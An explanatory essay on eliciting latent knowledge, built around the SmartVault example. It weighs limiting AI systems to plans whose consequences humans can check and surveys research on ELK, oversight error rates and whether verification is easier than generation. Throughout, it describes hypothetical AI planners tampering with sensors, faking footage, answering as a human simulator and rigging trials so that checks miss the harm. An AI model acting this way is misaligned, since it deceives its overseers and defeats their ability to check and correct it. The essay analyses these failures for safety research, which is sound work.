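# Restricting AI to plans that humans can check, as an alternative to eliciting latent knowledge

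## Hidden tampering and the option of using only plans people can check

Restricting an AI to plans that humans can check is a proposed safeguard for systems that search through many possible plans, forecast the results of each, and pick the one whose forecast people like best. People judge a forecast by what cameras and other instruments would show, but a plan can make those instruments show a good outcome without bringing one about. One response is to make the AI disclose whatever it has worked out about the plan. Under the proposed safeguard, people instead carry out only those plans whose important consequences they can establish for themselves.

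*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, raised both the possibility of hidden tampering and the option of using only plans people can check. Most of the report is about how to get an AI to disclose what it knows.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera, but she doesn't know how to work the actuators against a sophisticated thief, so she hands the controls to an AI. The AI has a *predictor* and a *planner*. The predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record if the vault performed those actions. The developers have people rate predicted videos and train a model to imitate the ratings. The planner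 then searches for action sequences that the model scores highly.

A person could follow some of these sequences from start to finish, but many are far too complicated. The design does not require anyone to follow them, because the raters only have to look at the predicted video. This lets the owner benefit from plans she could never have devised, but it also means that the raters can approve a plan that loses the diamond. Suppose the planner finds a sequence that lets the diamond be taken and leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal, or one that feeds the camera a false image. The predictor correctly forecasts footage of a diamond, the raters approve, and the vault carries out the plan. This is *sensor tampering*, which means making the sensors show a good outcome whatever has really happened. It does not require any intent to deceive, because the planner ranks plans by the predicted video,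 and a video of a convincing fake ranks as high as one of the real diamond.

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to guard against hidden tampering by adding cameras, having them watch one another, and asking the raters to pay closer attention. But they don't rely on these measures, because a capable enough planner might find a plan that fools every sensor at once. They also dislike that the owner would have to keep buying equipment to protect the diamond from her own security system.

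### Asking the predictor what happened

If a predictor correctly forecasts what a camera will show after it stops showing the room, the predictor's computation must somehow reflect the tampering. The question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" has a plain answer, and an owner who could get that answer would reject the plan without having to understand how the trick worked. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report truthfully what it knows about the world when people cannot check the answer. Christiano and colleagues use "knows" informally, without defining it, and work from cases in which the predictor plainly depends on a fact to get its forecasts right.

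A natural first attempt is to add a *reporter* to the predictor. The reporter is a second output that uses the same internal computation and answers questions in words. People can't give reliable answers about plans they don't understand, so the developers train the reporter on easier cases. They might have people label what happens when the vault is run by a weak AI whose attempts at tampering are obvious. They then hope that the reporter keeps answering honestly when the plans get harder.

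Two different reporters would pass this training. Suppose the predictor represents the world by recording what occupies each point in space, while the owner thinks of a diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. One reporter finds the diamond among the predictor's points and converts its position into the owner's terms. Christiano and colleagues call this the *direct translator*. The other, the *human simulator*, uses almost none of the predictor's work. It takes the footage and the actions, computes what a person who saw them would conclude, and outputs that conclusion. On every training example the person's conclusion is right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. Their answers differ only when the planner finds a plan that would fool a person, which is when the owner needs the reporter. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator,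 because it reproduces them and so fits the labels better than an honest reporter does.

Much of the 2021 report consists of attempts to break this tie, each followed by a case in which it fails. In one, a person operates the vault herself, tries to fool her colleagues, and then labels the footage, since she knows what she did. But a reporter that draws the best inferences human concepts allow would match her labels too, and it would still miss an attack that exploits a fact about transistors unknown to any human. AI assistants might teach people such facts, but a network may pick up knowledge in training far more easily than any assistant can explain it. Another attempt penalises complicated reporters, since a human simulator should have to contain a whole model of a person. This fails when the predictor's own model is large enough that a reporter needs to be more complicated to translate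 it than to imitate a person. Christiano and colleagues thought penalising slow reporters was more promising, but left that question open.

They want a method that works in the worst case, so one coherent counterexample is enough to reject a proposal, even if the proposal might work with most real systems. They also insist on *competitiveness*, the degree to which a safe system matches the performance, speed and cost of the unsafe one it would replace. An honest predictor that cost a hundred times as much to train would not count as a solution.

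### Doing without the plans nobody can follow

Early in the report, Christiano and colleagues accept that developers could avoid this risk by not using systems that "select incomprehensible plans based on predicted consequences". But they worry that such systems may be very effective, so somebody will have a strong incentive to deploy one anyway.

The *overseer* is the person or group who decides, with whatever tools they have, whether a plan may go ahead. A plan is *checkable* if the overseer can establish its important consequences without relying on the AI's word. The *checkable-only rule* is to carry out checkable plans and reject all others, however good their predicted outcomes look. A checkable plan need not be simple, since the overseer may be able to work through a long plan piece by piece. Even a short plan may be uncheckable if its effect depends on a hardware quirk the overseer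 has never heard of.

The owner handed the controls to the AI because she could not work out how to stop a sophisticated thief from taking the diamond. The rule excludes every plan she cannot assess, including those that would have stopped him. The AI can still save her labour and find plans that she would have overlooked but can recognise as sound once she sees them.

In return, the owner no longer needs a reporter that stays honest on questions harder than the ones in its training, which is where the proposals in the 2021 report fail. The reporter was trained on plans that people understood, with labels they were sure of, and the rule permits roughly those same plans. On such plans a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers, so it hardly matters which of the two the developers have ended up with. The owner also doesn't need an account of what it means for a network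 to know something, or tools for reading its internal states.

Safety then depends on the overseer judging correctly which plans she can check. If she wrongly believes she can check a plan, she may approve a bad one. Such a *false acceptance* is as harmful as a successful lie from the reporter would have been.

### ELK in 2026

How desirable it is to restrict AI to plans people can check depends partly on the prospects of solving ELK. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues expected that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding why it is so difficult. Nearly five years later, there has been more progress on understanding the difficulty than on solving the problem.

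Experimenters have made some progress on an easier version of the problem. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained language models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor tried to guess the secret. It did best with techniques that supply the opening words of a reply and let the model continue. Techniques that read the model's internal states also helped, though less. The experimenters could check the auditor's guesses because they had planted the secrets themselves. In the vault case, nobody knows the correct answers, and training may have favoured the human simulator from the start.

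*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method aimed more directly at the difficulty in the vault example. During training, the developers condition a language model on different levels of oversight quality, and at deployment they ask it for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator. This makes ingenious use of whatever the model has learned about evaluators, but it too relies on extrapolation, since no ideal evaluator was available during training.

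*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a narrower result than its title suggests. It models the situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for facts about the world, the AI's decisions and its reward, and whose arrows stand for causal influence. The AI gives an answer D to a question about some variable Y. An evaluator forms a best guess E about Y, and training rewards the AI when D matches E. Training cannot reward D for matching Y directly if the developers do not observe Y. An answer is honest if it gives the value of Y that is most probable under the AI's own model of the world.

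Now consider two goals that an AI might acquire from this training:

- U pays 1 if D is the most probable value of Y given what the AI observes, and 0 otherwise.
- Ũ pays 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise.

If the evaluator never errs in training, the same policies are optimal for both goals, so no amount of reward data can distinguish the goals. But if the evaluator errs in some circumstances outside training, the right answer there depends on the goal. A training method that does not favor any one of the AIs that perform optimally in training may therefore produce one that pursues Ũ. In the new circumstances, that AI will repeat the evaluator's mistake even though its own best estimate is different. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that labels computer code as correct or incorrect. Even if a human engineer's labels are all right in training, the AI could learn to predict either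 correctness or the engineer's verdict. These differ when the code's faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem shows only that such a method cannot guarantee an honest AI, not how often it would produce one. It also depends on indifference, so it would not apply if developers had good reason to think that their method favours honest reporters, as a successful penalty on human simulators would. Friedl and colleagues list feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, among the things for others to try. In other respects, their assumptions make ELK easier. The AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and every question refers unambiguously to one of them, so there is no gap between the predictor's points in space and the owner's "diamond". The proof will hold few surprises for readers who already accepted the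 2021 argument, but it identifies which assumptions cause the problem.

One of those assumptions, that the evaluator errs in some circumstances, bears directly on the checkable-only rule. An overseer who acts only where her judgement is reliable never enters those circumstances, and where she does act, an honest AI and an AI that simulates her will give the same answers. But a companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, then every robustly capable AI (one whose policy is optimal under every shift in circumstances) simulates the evaluator. This holds for almost all environments in which the AI's answer affects only its own reward. If an overseer has predictable blind spots among the plans she thinks she understands, training an AI on her verdicts would reward it for matching those blind spots.

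Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) answer the ELK challenge in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*; Ward is an author of both papers. Their "Scientist AI" estimates how probable a statement is given a fixed body of data, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Before training, a separate step rewrites most source text as a record of what somebody claimed. "The diamond is in the vault" would become "the guard wrote that the diamond is in the vault", and the original statement would remain as an unobserved fact whose probability the predictor has to estimate. A user can then ask about the fact itself, rather than only about what people say. Another component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements in plain language. The predictor uses its estimates for these statements in its final answer, which gives auditors some reasoning to inspect.

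The design is meant to prevent the human simulator. Its success depends on the bare statement coming to mean "this is true" and not "a careful person would believe this". Bengio and colleagues assume that the first meaning will prevail because a single fact can compactly explain many separate claims, and they say experiments must test this assumption. It resembles the 2021 hope that honest reporters would be simpler than dishonest ones, and it seems open to a similar objection. They also grant that ELK is "not fully resolved", since a network could hold beliefs in a form that its statements never express.

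Their larger claim is that safety does not require a full solution. They place the predictor behind a guardrail, which withholds an output if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of some specified harm by a set amount. A predictor is dangerous if too much risk remains even so. They then prove that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

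where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and C is a limit on how far training can multiply that share. The proof takes a few lines once one grants that a finite C exists. What matters is whether the product is small, and for that Bengio and colleagues have an argument and no measurement. A large harm would take many wrong safety estimates that fit together, random predictors almost never contain such a pattern, and training gives no reward for producing it. They picture a chatbot that harms 100 users, with 100 wrong safety judgements needed for each. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

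That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent, as they acknowledge, though the theorem itself does not assume this. The assumption might fail for a human simulator, a predictor that has learned to answer as people would. Its errors share a source, the limits of human judgement, so it might make thousands of matching errors as easily as one. The argument also leaves aside harms that a single modest mistake could cause, and the loss of one diamond may well be such a harm.

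## How a filter for checkable plans works and how it fails

To apply the checkable-only rule, an overseer can have the planner propose a plan, then try to establish what would happen if the vault carried it out. If she succeeds and likes the result, the plan goes ahead. If she finds harm, or cannot tell what would happen, she rejects the plan and the planner proposes another.

Let A be the set of all plans the planner can generate, and let F(a) be the rating of the forecast for plan a. Let V be the subset of A that contains the checkable plans, leaving out any that she can see are bad. Then:

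- an unrestricted planner carries out the plan in A with the highest F(a);
- a planner under the rule carries out the plan in V with the highest F(a).

The best forecast for a plan in V can never be better than the best forecast for a plan in A, and it will usually be worse. Some of that loss may not be real, because the plan with the best forecast in A may be one that fakes the footage.

Nobody can give the planner a list of the plans in V, so the system has only the overseer's verdicts to rely on. The set of plans she approves differs somewhat from V. She may reject a plan in V, which loses the owner a good option, or approve a plan outside V, which risks a false acceptance.

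### What it means to check a plan

"Checked" can mean at least four things, and a different kind of bad plan gets past each.

If the overseer looks only at the forecast, a plan that slides a photograph of the pedestal in front of the camera will pass. The rule does not count looking at the forecast alone as checking.

The overseer might instead go through the plan step by step and work out the result, but a person can understand every step of a plan without knowing its consequences. Suppose a plan cools the vault to 12 degrees, runs the fans in short bursts for an hour and then locks the outer door. She understands every instruction and concludes that the diamond will sit in a cold, locked room. But the cooling and the fans' vibration corrupt the memory of the computer that controls the locks and the camera. Like the transistor attack that Christiano and colleagues imagine, this relies on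 physics that people don't know. The overseer reasons correctly, but she is missing a premise and has no sign that she is missing it.

She can also learn the consequences without understanding the steps. If a mechanism lowers the pedestal into the floor whenever the door opens, she can test it a hundred times with a glass stone and look under the floor each time, even if she has no idea how it works. This kind of check is a small-scale or reversible trial, and it can fail when the real run differs from the trial in some way that matters. A diamond is heavier than a piece of glass of the same size, so a flap in the mechanism might hold under the glass but give way under the diamond.

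Finally, the plan might come with a certificate, such as a proof that a simple program can check. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) treat proof checkers as never accepting an incorrect proof. Suppose the proof establishes that the vault's door stays shut all night. The owner can rely on that without understanding the plan or the proof, but a thief can still come in through the roof, so somebody has to judge whether the proved statement covers everything she cares about.

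### Why a trial can miss tampering

Trials seem like the most natural way to widen the set of checkable plans, since they don't require the overseer to understand much. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes several ways they could fail. It considers cases where the AI has already acted and the owner then runs experiments to check whether the vault is as it seems. For example, another AI might help her build an X-ray machine to show her that the room is empty.

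The actuators and the sensors that record the experiment may be compromised, and there may be no sequence of actions that repairs them. The owner then thinks she is running the experiment the AI proposed, but she is watching something quite different. Relying on the same sensors and actuators as the AI might prevent this, because sabotaging them would cripple the AI too. The Alignment Research Center replies that the AI may have built other tools or copies of itself by then. The AI could also hide the information it needs in fine details of a harmless-looking video, or it might gain enough from the tampering to accept the damage. In the most extreme case, tiny machines replace everything in the room with fakes that pass almost any test. If someone cracks a fake egg, for example, the machines imitate the sound and make a yolk.

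An experiment can also do the tampering itself. If the owner asks an AI for an experiment that would reveal a problem, it may propose one that interferes with the sensors and produces alarming readings. If the AI can do this in any vault, the readings will be alarming whether or not anything was wrong beforehand. The owner could insist on experiments simple enough for her to understand, but then there may be none that finds the problem, because she is trying to outwit a much more capable system.

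Perhaps exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than faking new evidence. The owner could then treat a vault as suspect if a short sequence of actions produces signs of trouble. Against this, the post imagines an AI that can spend 10N + 100 steps tampering in such a way that undoing the work takes N steps. A simple attempt takes 200 steps and 10 to undo, so the test catches it. With 3,100 steps of tampering, exposure takes 300 steps, which is longer than the 200 needed to tamper with an innocent vault. The most thoroughly corrupted vault now passes the test. (The post's own illustration uses 1,100 steps, which gives only 100 to undo and so falls short of the 200, but the argument works for any N above 200.)

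These failures are possible, but the post makes no claim about how likely they are. They are less of a problem for the checkable-only rule than for the proposals the post was answering, because an overseer under the rule runs her trial before the plan goes ahead. Her instruments are sound at that point unless a plan she approved earlier has compromised them. She would also reject a plan that assembles machinery she can't account for, whatever later tests might show.

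Two difficulties remain. A trial carries out part of the plan, so rehearsing the fan plan could corrupt the computer's memory just as the real run would. And a trial that shortens or alters a plan may not show what the original would do. The Alignment Research Center imagines an AI whose first action is to install a device that cuts its own power if any of the AI's next 50,000 actions departs from a fixed sequence. Any altered version of that plan would stop, and the overseer would see a harmless failure.

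### How search finds the overseer's mistakes

Every form of checking lets through some bad plans. How much this matters depends on how the system chooses among the plans that pass.

Suppose the planner considers 1,000,000 plans, of which 1,000 tamper with the sensors. The overseer catches 99% of these, so 10 get through. She also approves 2,000 honest plans. The remaining 997,000 are honest too, but she can't tell what they would do.

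If the system picks at random from the 2,010 approved plans, the chance of tampering is 10 in 2,010, or about 0.5%. If it instead picks the approved plan with the best forecast, and faked readings score highest, the same ten mistaken approvals make tampering almost certain, because those ten plans are at the top of the list.

Checking plans one at a time doesn't help if the planner submits those with the best forecasts first. The tampering plans therefore come before the honest ones, and the overseer rejects an average of about 90 before one gets past her. The run of rejections wouldn't alarm her, because she also rejects about 499 of every 500 honest plans. To notice the problem, she would have to record the plans she rejected for tampering separately from those she couldn't follow.

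*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the general result for AI systems that generate many answers and submit one. If the system picks at random among the accepted answers, its success rate approaches the share of accepted answers that are right, but if it picks the highest-scoring answer, its success rate approaches the share that are right at the very top of the scores. An overseer who knows only her average accuracy therefore knows little about how well a planner will do when it picks the highest-scoring plan.

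Whether faked readings score best is an empirical question, but in the vault it seems plausible that they do. Honest footage may show smoke, a struggle or a moment when something hides the diamond, while faked footage can show an undisturbed diamond all night. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a simple case in which an agent can visit any of n risky states, and the state with the highest observed reward has the lowest true reward. The agent settles in that state permanently. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, it gets 1 − 1/n less true reward per step than the best policy. An agent that treats the readings only as evidence about true reward can do just as badly, since it has no way to learn which readings are false.

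But high scores don't always conceal errors. Iyengar compared two ways of choosing among a language model's answers. One submitted the answer with the highest combined score from many automated judges, and the other chose among answers that a single judge had accepted. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the first method succeeded 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for the second. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the first method succeeded only about 43% of the time, against 46–49% for the second. Neither test involved a search for answers that would fool the judges.

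Even random choice becomes dangerous if few honest plans pass. Let b be the share of plans that tamper, f the share of those that the overseer approves, and t the share of honest plans that she approves. The share of approved plans that tamper is then

bf / (bf + (1 − b)t).

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies this formula to machine-written mathematics, with t set to 1, and shows that the share of bad answers among those accepted rises as correct answers become rarer. If a cleverer thief left only 10 honest plans that the overseer could verify, half of the approved plans would tamper. The effect is milder in the original example, where 0.1% of all plans tamper but 0.5% of approved plans do, because the overseer rejects honest plans at a higher rate than tampering ones. The filter gives her 2,000 plans whose results she knows, but it does not make a random pick less likely to tamper.

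### The error rate a filter needs

If faked readings score best, the chance of disaster is the chance that at least one tampering plan passes. For a search of N plans drawn independently from the same mix, this is 1 − (1 − bf)^N, or roughly Nbf when the result is small. To keep the chance below r, the overseer needs

f ≤ r / (Nb), approximately.

The table keeps the example's proportions and varies only how many plans the planner considers.

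| Plans considered | Honest plans approved, on average | Chance of tampering at a 99% catch rate | Catch rate needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 10% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 63% | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | over 99.9% | 99.999% |

If the search grows tenfold, the rate of false acceptance must fall tenfold. These figures are for a single decision. If the vault chose a new plan every night for a year, and the owner wanted to keep the chance of tampering that year to 1%, the overseer could miss only about 3 tampering plans in 100 million.

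People can be that sure of some things. In discussing labels for training an honest reporter, Christiano and colleagues consider confidence "at the 10⁻⁹ level", an error rate of one in a billion, and don't find it extraordinary, especially if an AI critic points out how the person might be wrong. But they have in mind situations where people can be confident about what happened. A planner that searches a million plans for the best forecast may well find one of the rare cases where people are confident but wrong.

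Requiring approval from more reviewers lowers f if the reviewers don't share a blind spot. If three reviewers each independently missed 1% of tampering plans, and all three had to approve a plan, they would together miss one in a million. The theory of corrupted rewards makes the requirement precise. If at most q vantage points give false readings, an agent can learn the true value of an outcome by majority vote once it can observe that outcome from more than 2q of them. A plan that corrupts every sensor, or that relies on a fact no reviewer knows, violates this condition.

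Automated judges often make the same errors. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers were approved by at least six of eight language-model judges. Using the majority vote of nine judgements instead of a single judgement raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, the same change cut that share by a quarter, so extra reviewers can help when their mistakes differ.

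The error rate can also get worse as the planner improves. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs by 17 language models passed a fixed set of tests. The rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, a much stronger one. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed were more often faulty when they came from weaker models. The two findings are compatible because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but the tests are less likely to catch them. An overseer who caught 99% of one planner's tampering therefore cannot assume the same rate for its successor.

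The other way to reduce the risk is to search less hard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced a design by Jessica Taylor called a *quantilizer*. It ranks the actions in some trusted distribution and picks at random from the top fraction, instead of taking the best. Among the 2,010 approved plans, a random pick from the top 10% would be a tampering plan about 5% of the time, and a random pick from the top 1% about half the time. *When to use quantilization* explains that the method gives a guarantee that full optimisation lacks, because it caps how much more often the system may choose any action than the trusted distribution does. *Embedded Agency* (2019) cautions that narrowing the fraction will seem to improve performance while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

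Stopping early has a similar effect. Stroebl and colleagues let language models keep attempting short programming problems until a program passed the standard tests, then used a larger set of tests to check whether it was correct. A correct program earned 1 point, a faulty one lost between 0 and 8, and finding nothing scored 0. Even when the score ignored the computing used, the best limit was often fewer than ten attempts, because faulty programs tended to pass on the same problems that needed many attempts. For some weak models, when the penalty for a faulty program was high, it was best to make no attempts. In the vault example, even a random choice among approved plans is worthwhile only if losing the diamond is less than 200 times as bad as a successful plan is good.

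### What rejecting by default achieves

Under the checkable-only rule, the overseer rejects any plan when she can't say what it would do. A tampering plan can pass only if she reaches a definite but mistaken conclusion about its results. If she instead approved every plan in which she found no fault, a tampering plan would also pass whenever it was too complicated for her to see the trick. The checkable-only rule should therefore make f much smaller.

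Her remaining mistakes are those she has no reason to suspect. She rejects a plan when she notices a gap in her understanding, but she notices none in the fan plan. Telling her to be more careful would mostly make her reject more of the honest plans, which can increase the share of tampering among the plans she approves (see the formula above). She would do better to learn the missing fact about the computer's memory, which would let her catch every plan that depends on it.

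Rejecting every plan also has consequences, because the vault still does something, such as keeping its doors locked, and the thief may know how to get past locked doors. On harder tasks, the owner can verify fewer honest plans and is more tempted to approve a doubtful one. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical model of AI systems that build on their own accepted discoveries, finds that lowering the rate of false acceptance takes more checking effort near the frontier of what is known. It also finds that invalid results stay in the accepted stock and can influence what the system generates next. The vault has a similar problem, since one false acceptance may compromise the sensors the owner needs for her next trial. If she cannot check more accurately, she has to limit how hard the planner searches, or train it so that it gains nothing by finding plans that mislead her.

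## Whether checking a plan is easier than devising one

The checkable-only rule is useful only if the owner can check plans that she could not have devised herself, or could have devised only with far more work. Some researchers think checking is much easier than devising in almost every field. Others think this impression comes from a biased choice of examples.

### The case that checking is easier

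The clearest examples come from mathematics. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and publishes only the product, finding the two primes is practically impossible. But Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out that confirming a proposed answer takes a split second. Roughly, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of those it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve.

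In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), a defence of OpenAI's research strategy, Jan Leike extends the idea beyond mathematics and argues that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Employers spend far less time judging work than their staff spend doing it, but they must get some idea of who is doing well, or promotions and dismissals would be more or less random. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike adds that people can see who won a chess game without understanding a player's strategy. The vault is harder to judge than chess because the footage is only evidence of the result, while the position on the board is the result itself.

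Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2021 report on ELK, holds a similar view. He writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Elsewhere he gives the examples of a mediocre computer scientist, who can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one, and a physicist, who can confirm that general relativity explains the known phenomena far more easily than she could have invented it. He attaches conditions to some of his examples, saying that judging someone else's software is easier than writing it if the judge can use the program, get clear explanations of it and have its author write good tests.

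If Christiano is right that checking a plan is easier than devising one, people can delegate a task to somebody more capable, check the result, and keep it only if it is good. Restricting AI to plans that humans can check is a strict form of this delegation.

The advantage varies greatly between tasks, and sometimes there is none. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, but that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics contest. The owner of the vault might spend a month studying how heat and vibration affect its computer, and then need only minutes to check any plan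 for those effects.

### The program that halts

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the analogy with NP shows much less than people suppose. A problem belongs to NP because its solutions are easy to check, so the analogy shows only that checking is easier than solving among problems chosen for being easy to check. Wentworth gives an example outside NP in which checking is harder than generating. Anyone who can program can write a program that eventually halts, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

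The example uses "generation" in a different sense from the analogy. Solving a problem in NP means finding an answer to a question that somebody else has set. Someone asked for a program that halts can choose one that obviously does, while the checker has to deal with any program submitted. Similarly, it is easy to produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm that a given 2,000-digit number was made this way. The check is quick if the number's maker also supplies the primes. Whether people can check something may therefore depend on what its maker provides with it.

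The overseer doesn't have to reach a verdict on every plan the vault's planner chooses to submit, though her position otherwise looks like that of the person checking programs. Christiano makes this point in reply to Wentworth, saying that if he asked for a program that halts and received one he couldn't follow, he would send it back and ask for another. Many programs obviously halt, such as those with no loops and no calls to themselves. The impossibility result rules out a method that works for all programs, and he doesn't need one.

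Wentworth answers that asking again is less promising against an adversary, who will look for a program that seems obvious to the checker but isn't. Christiano accepts that such tricks exist, but expects that somebody could point out the trick to him and that he would then stop thinking the program obvious. He also accepts that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, since an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to look everywhere. But he thinks it is easy to confirm a correct claim that a particular flaw exists. He looked at entries from a contest in writing programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

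Wentworth doubts that this is much evidence, because people who met a flaw they couldn't confirm, even after somebody pointed it out, would mostly fail to notice that they had met one. Christiano responds that researchers can look for less extreme cases, such as flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and that with software they can settle the argument by carrying out the attack. This seems right, and it means that experiments could reduce the disagreement. But it only partly helps the owner. A demonstrated flaw is a good reason to reject a plan, but she can't infer what a plan will do from a failure to find one. To approve a plan under the rule, she has to know its important consequences, which is closer to the harder task of showing that software is secure.

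### Faults that buyers never notice

Wentworth argues mostly from ordinary purchases rather than from computability. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) claims that if he researched his keyboard, carpet, refrigerator or any other item in his house in depth, he would usually find a fault that had made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice such faults, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He has given chairs and desks as an example. People adjust to an awkward position without thinking about it, and by the time their necks hurt they can't easily tell why.

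Wentworth says he could not write down a test for whether a given refrigerator model is the best one for his own long-term values, because he doesn't understand those values well enough. Even a mathematical proof that it was the best would not help him, since he could not tell whether its assumptions about what he wants were right. He has similar doubts about checking a large piece of code from a contractor. Tools exist for proving that code meets a *specification*, a precise statement of what it must do, but he thinks writing the specification is usually at least as much work as writing the code.

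These examples are good evidence that checking is often hard, but weaker evidence that it is harder than devising. Someone who can't identify the best refrigerator can't build it either, but he can confirm that the one he bought keeps milk cold, and he is far better off than if he had to make his own. A reader of Wentworth's essay objects that learning about popular products mostly improves his opinion of them, because they contain clever ideas he would never have had time to work out.

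Both sides can therefore agree about the refrigerator and disagree about AI, because they differ over how much the unnoticed faults matter. Wentworth's considered position is that if even one property of a system is both necessary for survival and hard to verify, people cannot safely outsource getting that property right, however many of the system's other properties they can verify. Refrigerators had a serious fault of this kind. For decades, owners could check that their refrigerators worked, but no buyer would have thought to check whether the gases inside would damage the ozone layer if they escaped, as the gases in many refrigerators did.

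For the vault, the overseer therefore needs a correct list of the consequences that matter and a reliable way to establish each one. The diamond's owner is better placed than the refrigerator's buyer because her main aim is easy to state. But she probably also wants the guards unharmed and the neighbours' power left on, and the more such aims she has, the more likely she is to leave one off the list.

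### Which of these claims the rule depends on

The rule does not require checking to always be easier than devising. Leike mentions that writing one's own signature is easier than deciding whether a scribble is genuine, and that encrypting a picture is easy but telling whether scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. The overseer would reject a plan that was as hard to check as the scrambled data, or as a program that may or may not halt.

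What the owner does need is a supply of good plans that the overseer can check at a reasonable price, and asking again isn't free. Let c be the time the overseer spends checking a plan she ends up approving, r the time she spends on each plan she rejects, and p the chance that she approves any given proposal. If the proposals are independent, the average time she spends to get one approved plan is

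c + r(1 − p)/p.

Suppose that she could devise a comparable plan herself in 100 hours, that c is 5 hours, and that r is half an hour. If she can approve one proposal in 20, she spends about 15 hours, and the AI has saved her most of the work. If she can approve only one in 500, roughly the rate for honest plans in the earlier example of a million plans, she spends about 255 hours and would do better without the AI. Each plan is easier to check than to devise in both cases, so that fact alone doesn't settle whether the rule is useful. The planner could raise p by learning which plans she can follow, but it might also learn what fools her.

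The rule also works only if the overseer is rarely wrong when she feels sure. A commenter on Wentworth's essay suggests that a good code reviewer rarely misreads code she is sure about, which may be true of code written by colleagues who want it to work.

Leike warns that inputs designed to deceive may be a lot harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. He gives the hypothetical case of a reviewer who doesn't know that someone can plant a hidden weakness in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in training it. She could read every line of a malicious training program and find nothing wrong. She would be like the overseer who approves the fan plan without knowing what vibration does to the computer's memory. Leike also leaves open whether code that is too dangerous to run is still easier to evaluate than to write. He says rewriting such code from scratch might be easier than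 finding a hidden flaw in it. The overseer is often in a similar situation, because she has to decide before the vault carries out the plan.

Wentworth and Christiano disagree about how rare confident mistakes must be. Wentworth argues that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing one carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replies that the same penalty for errors in papers would leave nobody feeling competent to write them either. He thinks delegation to AI, like the control of fraud, needs only a meaningful chance of catching wrongdoing.

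That standard is too low for the vault. A modest chance of being caught deters a fraudster who fears prison, but the vault's planner loses nothing when a plan is rejected, and wrongly accepting a single plan may lose the diamond. Christiano's standard is more plausible where developers can retrain or withdraw the system after detecting an attempt, and where undetected attempts do limited damage.

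### How often people miss errors

It is difficult to measure how well people judge work that is too hard for them, because the experimenter also needs to know the right answer. Leike describes a way around this, in which the experimenter takes a real question and an answer to it, then alters the answer to introduce a flaw. Each evaluator sees one of the two versions at random and looks for a flaw. The experimenter knows what was altered, so she can count the evaluators' mistakes. Members of his audience worried that evaluators might learn to spot signs of editing instead of errors, and he agreed that this could be difficult to avoid.

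Leike and his colleagues had asked evaluators to find flaws in summaries of texts. Some summaries were written by an AI, some by people, and some by people who had deliberately planted a subtle error. Evaluators found more flaws in all three groups when they could read criticisms written by a language model. Leike puts the increase at 50%, on a task that he does not consider hard for humans. He presents this as good news about AI assistance, but it also means that unassisted evaluators were missing at least a third of the flaws that people could recognise. Leike suggests that they may not have been very careful. Missing a flaw doesn't always lead an evaluator to accept a bad summary, since they might reject it for another fault. However, Leike acknowledged in the talk that people tend to plant flaws that are not difficult to find, and a capable planner might hide flaws better.

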